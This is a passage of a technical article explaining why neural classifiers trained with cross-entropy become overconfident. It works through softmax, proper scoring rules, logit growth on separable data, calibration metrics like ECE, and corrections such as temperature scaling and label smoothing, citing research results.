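# Why classifiers trained with cross-entropy become overconfident, and how label smoothing and temperature scaling correct them

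## What calibrated probabilities are, and why cross-entropy should produce them

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of K possible classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a language model choosing its next token (a word or piece of a word) has tens of thousands. Most classifiers also give a probability for every class, and people act on those probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hospital that hands a case to a doctor whenever the network's confidence in its diagnosis is low. This works only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low and rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

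A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so predictions made with 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning their probabilities are more extreme than their accuracy justifies.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so forecasts in that range were slightly too low. This check requires many forecasts, because a single dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong.

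### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces one raw score for each class, the logit z. Logits can take any value, negative ones included, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies a photograph and produces logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (which total slightly over 1 because of rounding). The network's answer is "cat", and its confidence, the probability of its top answer, is 0.94.

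The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A lead of 3 therefore makes cat about 20 times as probable as dog. Doubling all the logits, to 8, 2 and 0, gives cat a probability of 0.997 but leaves the ranking of the classes, and so the predicted class, unchanged. A network can therefore become much more confident without becoming any more accurate.

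Entropy measures how spread out a predicted distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.10 nats. The cat prediction has an entropy of 0.27 nats, and the version with doubled logits has 0.02. Low entropy is appropriate when a photograph is easy to classify.

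### What calibration requires

Guo and colleagues' formal definition of perfect calibration concerns the top answer alone. Write Ŷ for the network's answer, Y for the correct one and P̂ for the confidence. Then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a network is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 to be right. If only 65 are right, the network is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident.

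Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and warn that it is weaker than it looks, since it checks only the probability of the top answer. A stricter version, classwise calibration, also checks the probabilities of the other classes: of all the photographs to which the network gives a 5% chance of being a dog, 5% should show dogs. The strictest version checks all the probabilities together: among all photographs with the prediction (0.94, 0.05, 0.02), the three animals should appear in those proportions. With two classes, the three definitions coincide. Here, calibration means confidence calibration unless a stronger version is named.

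Calibration is also different from accuracy. If three species of iris are equally common, a model that assigns each a probability of one third for every flower is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the species apart. Users want a model that separates the classes well and also gives calibrated probabilities.

Being able to take probabilities at face value matters most when errors have unequal costs. Suppose a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss. The best rule, as Silva Filho and colleagues show, is to raise the alarm only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. If an overconfident model assigns 0.94 to cases where the alarm is correct only 70% of the time, following the rule means raising the alarm at an average cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, when staying silent would cost 0.7. The model may well have ranked its cases correctly, and the extra cost comes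 entirely from the inflated probability.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

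Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here n is the total number of predictions, M is the number of bins, and n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. To illustrate the calculation, suppose we have 100 predictions in three bins.

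| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.13. The model is overconfident in its two upper bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest, and both faults add to the total because the formula uses absolute gaps. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.70) from average confidence (0.81) gives only 0.11, because the underconfident bin cancels part of the excess. ECE measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction, which the diagram shows. It also depends on the choice of bins, and it is zero for the useless iris model, which is why Silva Filho and colleagues advise reading it together with a measure like cross-entropy.

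### Why cross-entropy rewards the true frequencies

Training data rarely come with probabilities attached. Each photograph has a hard label, which gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest: (1, 0, 0) for a cat. The cross-entropy between a target distribution q and a prediction p is

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, only the correct class's term remains, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that class. For the prediction above, the loss is 0.07 nats if the animal is a cat and 4.07 if it is a fox. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, which is the same as maximising the likelihood, the product of the probabilities the network gives the observed labels.

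Cross-entropy favors accurate probabilities when averaged over many examples, even though the loss on each example depends only on the probability predicted for the class that occurred. Silva Filho and colleagues raise this dependence as an objection. On an example of class 1, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss, 0.22 nats. But if the true class frequencies are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the first prediction has an average loss of 0.50 nats and the second 0.64, because the second gives too little probability to class 2.

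The general result takes one line of algebra. Let q now be the true frequencies of the labels for a given kind of input. Adding and subtracting the entropy of q splits the expected loss in two:

$$H(q, p) = \underbrace{-\sum_{k} q_k \log q_k}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{k} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{KL divergence from } q \text{ to } p}$$

The first term depends only on the true label probabilities. Even a perfect predictor has this loss, because the input does not fully determine the label. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are identical, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality.

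Suppose the photograph is blurry, and that of all photographs like it 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. The entropy of these frequencies is 0.80 nats. The network's prediction of (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) has an expected loss of 1.07, so its overconfidence adds 0.26 nats per photograph (the figures are rounded). Only a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) removes this excess. The same holds for every other kind of input, so given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to produce any prediction for any input, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the true frequencies everywhere. Such a model is calibrated, because the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 will be right 80% of the time.

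Statisticians call losses with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecaster whose reward depends on her forecast and on what then happens. The scoring rule is proper if reporting her true belief maximizes her expected reward, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a lower expected reward. Cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the hard label, are both strictly proper when their signs are reversed to make them rewards. Gneiting and Raftery trace the reversed cross-entropy, called the logarithmic score, back at least to 1952. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wrong prediction raises the expected loss by the KL divergence under cross-entropy and by the squared distance between p and q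 under the Brier score.

Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If the chance of rain is 70%, quoting 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while quoting 1 scores 0.70, so she does better by claiming certainty. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because with two classes a forecast of 0.51 for the right answer scores the same as one of 0.99. Overconfidence would be unsurprising in a network trained on either rule. Cross-entropy, by contrast, assigns an infinite loss to a claim of certainty that turns out wrong.

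### Where the guarantee stops

The argument so far applies to the best possible predictor, which no one expects a real network to be. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model can be calibrated without being the best possible predictor. For two classes and any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its output probabilities with other values lowers its expected loss. If 70% of the cases to which a model gives 0.94 are positive, for example, replacing 0.94 with 0.70 lowers the loss. A miscalibrated model can therefore be improved by adjusting its output probabilities, without extracting any more information from the inputs.

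Temperature scaling and label smoothing are the main ways to get this improvement. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data after training. With T = 2, the cat prediction would fall from 0.94 to 0.74. Label smoothing changes the training targets to a weighted average of the hard label, with weight 1 − α, and the uniform distribution, with weight α. With α = 0.1, the target for a cat becomes roughly (0.93, 0.03, 0.03).

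One possible reason a classifier trained with cross-entropy still needs correction is that the model is too rigid to match the true frequencies. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax with logits that are linear in the input. Their inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for class 0 and between −1 and 3 for class 1, with the classes equally common. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. Even with unlimited data, the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives class 1 a probability of about 0.79 at an input of 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5.

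Deep networks are far more flexible than that, so rigidity should be less of a problem, but their probabilities are still extreme. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on hindering the copying of image classifiers through their outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The median probability for the other nine classes combined was less than one in a million. For those predictions to be calibrated, the more confident half would need to contain fewer than one error per million. Showing overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy. Guo and colleagues did this in 2017 and found that a deep network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Some newer networks are much better calibrated. Still, flexible networks trained with cross-entropy often end up far from the true frequencies, even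 though the expected loss is lowest there.

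## How fitting the training labels exactly drives probabilities towards 0 and 1

Cross-entropy averaged over every input a network might meet is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies. Training instead minimizes the average over a fixed set of examples, each with one hard label. A network with enough parameters can fit all of those labels, and its training loss then approaches zero only as the probability of each example's labelled class approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. Softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so training can keep pushing the probabilities towards those values for as long as it runs.

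### The gradient is the prediction minus the label

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the change depends on the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The calculation starts from the slope with respect to the logits. For an example whose correct class is t, the loss is

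$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating −z_t with respect to a logit z_k gives −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the logarithm gives e^{z_k} divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_k. Together,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where y is the hard label. If the photograph with the prediction (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) for cat, dog and fox does show a cat, the gradient is about (−0.06, 0.05, 0.02). A descent step moves against the gradient, raising the cat logit and lowering the other two. The network already had the right answer, and the step makes it more confident.

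The gradient is zero only if the prediction equals the label, which requires a probability of exactly 1 for cat. Every exponential is positive, so dog and fox always keep some probability while the logits are finite. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, express the gradient through the margin m, the lead of the correct logit over all the others combined:

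$$m = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

With two classes, the margin is the correct logit minus the other logit. As the margin grows, the gradient on the correct logit shrinks quickly in magnitude, from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but it keeps the same sign.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error between a network's logits and fixed targets rises again when a logit overshoots its target. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, a 2026 comparison of confidence measures, reports logit vectors about 15 times as long after cross-entropy training as after squared-error training.

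### Why the logits grow without limit

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, and multiply all its logits by a constant c greater than 1. The loss on one example becomes

$$L(c) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{-c\,(z_t - z_j)}\Big)$$

The correct logit is the largest, so every difference in the exponents is positive and every exponential shrinks as c grows. The loss on the cat photograph is 0.066 at c = 1, 0.003 at c = 2 and 0.0001 at c = 3. A misclassified example counteracts this decrease, because its loss rises roughly in proportion to c. If the animal is a fox, doubling the logits raises the loss from 4.07 to 8.00. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss.

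A network's logits are easy to scale because its last layer is linear. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by c multiplies the logits by c. In a network of L layers with no bias terms and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), multiplying every weight by a positive c multiplies the logits by c to the power L. Raising all the weights of such a three-layer network by 10% scales up its logits by about 33%.

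A model with a single weight shows how fast this growth is. Let there be two classes, one training example and a margin equal to the weight w. Once w is fairly large the gradient has size e^{−w}, so under gradient descent with a small step size

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e^{-w} \quad \Rightarrow \quad w \approx \log t, \qquad L \approx \frac{1}{t}$$

where t is the training time. The weight is about 4.6 at t = 100, 9.2 at t = 10,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Each hundredfold increase in training time adds the same 4.6 to the margin and divides the probability of the wrong class by 100.

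Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers generally behave this way when the training data are separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. Adding a small multiple of any separating weight vector to the current weights raises the margin of every example, which lowers every example's loss. The loss therefore always slopes downhill in that direction, so at finite weights the gradient is never zero and the loss has no minimum. Gradient descent with a small enough step size does bring the gradient to zero in the limit, so the weights must go to infinity.

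Their main theorem describes the path:

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ is a fixed vector, the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of w therefore grows like the logarithm of training time while its direction converges to that of ŵ. Increasing the length without changing the direction makes the model more confident but leaves its predicted classes the same. Soudry and colleagues proved the same result for softmax cross-entropy with more than two classes.

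The direction converges slowly, with its distance from the limit shrinking like 1/log t while the training loss falls like 1/t. The boundary can therefore keep improving long after the loss has become negligible, which gives engineers a reason to keep training even though the logits grow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the result about direction to deep networks without activation functions, under some conditions on convergence. Soudry and colleagues proved it for ordinary deep networks only in special cases, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed.

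### Memorised labels hide the true frequencies

Extreme probabilities would be fine if the labels were certain. Suppose instead that 70% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show cats and 30% show dogs, and that the training set contains seven such photographs labelled cat and three labelled dog.

If the ten photographs are identical, the network has to give them all the same probability p of being a cat. The average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the cat logit is p − 0.7. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where the logit difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The conflicting labels keep the optimal logit difference finite, and the prediction is calibrated because it matches the fraction of the photographs labelled as cats.

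If the ten photographs differ in even a few pixels, a flexible network can give each its own probability p of being a cat. The gradient is then p − 1 for each of the seven cats and p for each of the three dogs. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 for the cats and towards 0 for the dogs. The labels no longer conflict because no input occurs twice, and none of the ten predictions reflects the 7-to-3 ratio.

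The network might give an eleventh photograph of the same kind a 0.99 probability of being a cat because it resembles one of the seven labelled cat. Such a prediction will be right 70% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.39 nats, compared with 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7. If the network also gives the correct label of each of the ten training photographs a probability of 0.99, its average loss on them is 0.01, so the training loss does not show that the network is overconfident.

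*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves this for logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples. In their setting the labels are random given the input, so no rule classifies new inputs perfectly, but the training set is still separable because the model has enough parameters to fit the noise. Gradient descent therefore sends the weights to infinity, and the predicted probabilities for new inputs go to 0 or 1 while the true ones stay in between. Wu and colleagues proved that the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities remains above a positive constant, and that the loss on new data grows without bound. If training stops at the right time, the gap instead shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. However, the stopping time in their proof depends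 on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Overconfidence can also arise in models that never memorise their training labels.

### How larger logits affect test loss

A second example shows what scaling does to new data. Take a two-class model with a margin of +1 on 90% of test cases, which it gets right, and −1 on the other 10%, which it gets wrong. Now multiply its logits by c. Accuracy stays at 90%, and the test loss is

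$$0.9 \log(1 + e^{-c}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{c})$$

All the predictions have the same confidence, 1/(1 + e^{−c}), so the ECE is the gap between that number and 0.9. To calculate the training loss, suppose every training example has a margin of +1 before scaling.

| c | Training loss | Confidence | ECE | Test loss from correct cases | Test loss from errors | Total test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
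| 1 | 0.313 | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.093 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At c = 1 the model is underconfident, so the first increase in its logits improves both calibration and test loss. Test loss is lowest at c = log 9, or about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. Beyond that point the training loss continues to fall, but the test loss rises because the correct cases already contribute little loss, while each error adds about c nats.

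At large c, ECE levels off at 0.10, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and accuracy is 0.9. The test loss has no upper bound and rises by about 0.1 for every unit of c. A network's test loss can therefore grow rapidly while its ECE hardly changes.

Larger margins make calibration worse only once a model is already overconfident. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the side effects of cheaper training, argues from the ECE formula that when a bin's confidence already exceeds its accuracy, larger margins widen the gap unless accuracy rises too.

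Soudry and colleagues proved that the factor c grows like log t, where t is training time. The validation loss must therefore eventually grow at least that fast if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example. They illustrated this by training a convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
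|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. The network was making fewer mistakes, but each one added more to the loss on average.

### The evidence from 2017 and 2020

Guo and colleagues had noticed the same split in 2017, when they trained a 110-layer ResNet (a deep image network whose layers add to their input) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value, and test error and test loss both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, test loss rose again while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not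 in its choice of class.

They also varied one design feature at a time and measured ECE:

- Depth and width: on CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and as they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet. Classification error tended to fall.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training: adding it to a six-layer convolutional network made calibration worse and accuracy slightly better, at both high and low learning rates.
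- Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step: a 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated with more of it, and calibration went on improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

The results for size and weight decay fit the account above. Larger networks can fit the training labels more completely, and weight decay opposes the growth of the weights. Batch normalisation is harder to explain this way, and Guo and colleagues could not pinpoint how it affects predictions. They also wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these features. Changing a network's depth changes many things besides the size of its logits, so the experiments establish only an association.

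Berta and colleagues later explained how test loss and test error can move in opposite directions. They split the loss into calibration error, which correcting the output probabilities can remove, and refinement error, which remains after the best such correction. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minimums at different epochs. Test loss can therefore rise while the classifier is still getting better at separating the classes.

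Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, investigated which test images caused the rise. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 150 and 250, and tracked correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose markedly. The whole increase came from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified ones continued to fall. Entropy fell in both groups, so wrong predictions became more confident along with right ones. Test ECE rose over the same period. The table for the two-class model shows the same pattern between c = 2.2 and c = 10.

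Mukhoti and colleagues attributed the rise in confidence to growing weights. They compared the last-layer weights of a network trained with cross-entropy to those of networks trained with focal loss, an alternative that puts less emphasis on examples the network already gets right. The cross-entropy network's weights started smaller but became larger between epochs 150 and 250, just as its calibration was deteriorating. This timing supports their explanation, but changing the loss function affects more than the weights, so the comparison does not isolate weight growth as the cause.

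### Tests of the account since 2025

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether training mainly scales up the logits once the network has fitted the labels. It uses small networks that learn arithmetic modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their weight updates lined up with the direction that only enlarges the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper also introduces an optimiser that removes the part of each layer's gradient parallel to that layer's current weights, so that an update can turn the weights but cannot simply scale them.

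If stretching causes most overconfidence, this optimiser should produce well-calibrated networks. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with only 5,000 training images. Across 20 runs of a ResNet-18, it matched the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent, about 75%, while lowering the average largest logit from 13.6 to 13.0 and raising entropy from 0.208 to 0.224 nats. ECE was 0.161 instead of 0.168, a difference that could easily be chance. In five runs of a wider network, the largest logit fell much further, from 12.1 to 8.7, and ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.12, a statistically significant drop.

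These effects were in the predicted direction, but most of the overconfidence remained. One reason may be that the optimiser did not stop the weights from growing. In the ResNet-18 runs, the final weights had the same norm (79.7) under both methods. A step at right angles to the weight vector still lengthens it, by Pythagoras' theorem. A network can also raise its logits by turning its last-layer weights towards the features of the training images. Hedges' experiment shows that removing one route to larger logits helps a little, but not how much overconfidence would remain if the logits could not grow at all.

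Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked calibration on training and test images as networks trained. Their main experiments used a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. ECE on the training images rose at first and later fell towards zero. They proved why it has to fall: once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training ECE is at most K − 1 times the average of e^{−m}, where K is the number of classes and m here is the correct logit minus the largest other logit. Accuracy on those images is then 100%, so confidence near 100% is calibrated. Test ECE did not reliably fall, and in some runs it rose while training ECE was falling.

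The most extreme case in those experiments was Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions. It produced unusually large training margins, a training ECE near zero and a persistently high test ECE. The contrast was weaker in a 20-layer ResNet scored at its best validation step, where Muon's test ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.061 for the common optimiser AdamW and 0.081 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. All of these networks were small image classifiers, and Morosini and colleagues leave language models to future work.

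### What limits the growth in practice

A finite training run can still reach a computed probability of exactly 1, because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^{−m} to 1 has no effect once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, so standard software computes the probability of the correct class as exactly 1 and the gradient on its logit as exactly 0. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, this happens at a margin of about 5.5, or a confidence of 0.996. Barron and colleagues point out that the gradients on the other logits are not rounded to 0, so training continues to push those logits down. They wrote a version of cross-entropy without this fault, and with it the margins of small networks trained on modular arithmetic grew smoothly past 16.6.

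Once that fault was repaired, weight decay determined where the margins stopped growing. Under plain gradient descent, growth ends when weight decay balances the gradient. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. A tiny gradient therefore moves the weights almost as far as a large one, as long as it is well above ε. Barron and colleagues calculated that margins should level off near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual setting, and their experiments with weight decay matched this over many values of ε. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

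In the one-weight model, the final confidence depends heavily on the optimiser. With a weight decay of 0.0005, a common value for image classifiers, plain gradient descent settles where 1/(1 + e^w) = 0.0005w. This gives a margin of 5.8 and a confidence of 0.997, which is calibrated only if the model is wrong on 3 cases in 1,000. With the same weight decay, AdamW settles at a margin of 22.9, where the probability of the wrong class is about one in ten billion.

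## Overconfidence without memorisation, and networks that are not overconfident

A network that can fit every training label can become overconfident because its logits can grow without limit. If this were the only cause of overconfidence, a model with far fewer parameters than training examples would be calibrated. Logistic regression is a good test of this because, with enough noisy examples, no set of weights fits all the labels, and the weights with the lowest training loss are finite.

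### Logistic regression with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied this case under favourable conditions. In their setting the labels really do follow a logistic model, so an input x belongs to class 1 with probability

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w_\star \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where w⋆ is the true weight vector. Training sees n examples with d features each and picks the weights ŵ that minimise cross-entropy. The model has the right form, so it is not too rigid, and n is much larger than d, so it cannot memorise its labels.

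It is overconfident anyway. For every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1, Bai and colleagues proved that the true frequency of class 1 falls short of p by an amount that settles, for small d/n, at approximately

$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f}(x) = p) \;\approx\; C_p \, \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

where f̂(x) is the model's stated probability and C_p depends on p and on the length of w⋆. Doubling the number of examples per feature roughly halves the excess but does not change its sign.

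The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, no regularisation, and a number of features d that grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Textbook statistics instead holds d fixed while n grows. In that case, random error of order 1/√n outweighs the bias of order d/n, and the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident at a given level. When d grows with n, the random error averages out and the bias remains.

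In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the calibration curves almost coincided with the theoretical ones. Bai and colleagues also fitted a five-class version of logistic regression to 25,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values, and it was overconfident on test images. When they replaced the labels with ones sampled from the fitted model, which made the model's form exactly right, the overconfidence got worse. The model has 15,360 weights, which is not far fewer than the number of images.

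### A weight vector that is too long and points slightly the wrong way

The theorem rests on an exact formula with a simple geometric meaning. Let θ be the angle between ŵ and w⋆, and split w⋆ into a part along ŵ and a part at right angles to it. The model's logit determines what the first part contributes to the true logit. It carries no information about the second part, whose contribution is independent Gaussian noise when the inputs are Gaussian. Among inputs with stated probability p, the true frequency of class 1 is therefore

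$$q(p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}\rVert}\cos\theta \;\sigma^{-1}(p) \;+\; \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta \; Z\right)\right]$$

Here Z is a standard normal variable and σ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the logit that corresponds to p.

Suppose the true vector has length 2, the estimated one has length 2.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. A stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20. Correcting for the length multiplies this logit by 2/2.2, which gives 2.00, or a probability of 0.88. Correcting for the angle multiplies it by 0.95, which gives 1.90, or 0.87. The angle also adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.31 = 0.62. Since σ flattens as it approaches 1, a downward error in the logit lowers the probability more than an equal upward error raises it, so the average probability drops to 0.85.

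| Estimated weights | True frequency when the model states 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Right length, right direction | 0.900 |
| Too long (2.2), right direction | 0.881 |
| Right length (2), cosine 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Too long (2.2), cosine 0.95 | 0.854 |

The third row shows that a weight vector pointing slightly the wrong way would be overconfident even if it had exactly the true length. To be calibrated, it has to be shorter, with a length of about 1.77 in this example.

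The excess length comes from fitting a finite sample. At the minimum of the training loss the slope along ŵ itself is zero, which means

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\sigma(\hat{z}_i) - y_i\big)\,\hat{z}_i = 0, \qquad \hat{z}_i = \hat{w} \cdot x_i$$

so neither stretching nor shrinking the vector would lower the training loss. But training also chose the direction of ŵ to suit these particular labels, noise included. The logits therefore agree with the training labels somewhat better than they will agree with new ones, and a length that is right for the training set is too great for new data. The model does not have to memorise any single label for this to happen.

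The effect can be large even at sample sizes that statisticians used to consider safe. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features, or five examples per feature. The estimated coefficients were centred on about 1.5 times their true values, and their standard deviation was 4.75, whereas the textbook formula predicts 2.66. These figures imply a weight vector about 1.8 times as long as the true one, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to it. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a predicted probability of 0.90 would correspond to a true frequency of about 0.7.

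Because both errors act on the logit, a simple correction of the logit can undo them on average. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) constructed a predictor that blends the model's logit with random noise and averages over the noise, using more noise when the angle is wider. They proved that it is calibrated in the same kind of limit, and that no other transformation of the logit comes closer to the true probabilities. They can estimate the unknown angle from the training data. They also studied Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, both fitted on held-out data. If σ is the cumulative normal curve, which closely resembles the logistic one, Platt scaling converges to their predictor as the held-out set grows. When the curve is symmetric about zero, the added number vanishes and Platt scaling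 reduces to temperature scaling. In the worked case, the temperature would be about 1.24.

The shape of σ matters too. Bai and colleagues extended their theorem to other symmetric, increasing curves, each trained with the loss that suits it, and proved that the model is overconfident at any probability above 0.5 where the curve is concave (bends downwards). The logistic curve is concave at every positive logit. To obtain underconfidence they had to construct a curve that bends upwards just above zero:

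$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

with the value 0 below that range and 1 above it. In simulations this model was underconfident, but only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Every such curve has to level off as it approaches 1, so none can produce underconfidence at all levels. Within this family of unregularised models, overconfidence is the normal outcome.

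### Regularisation and the number of parameters

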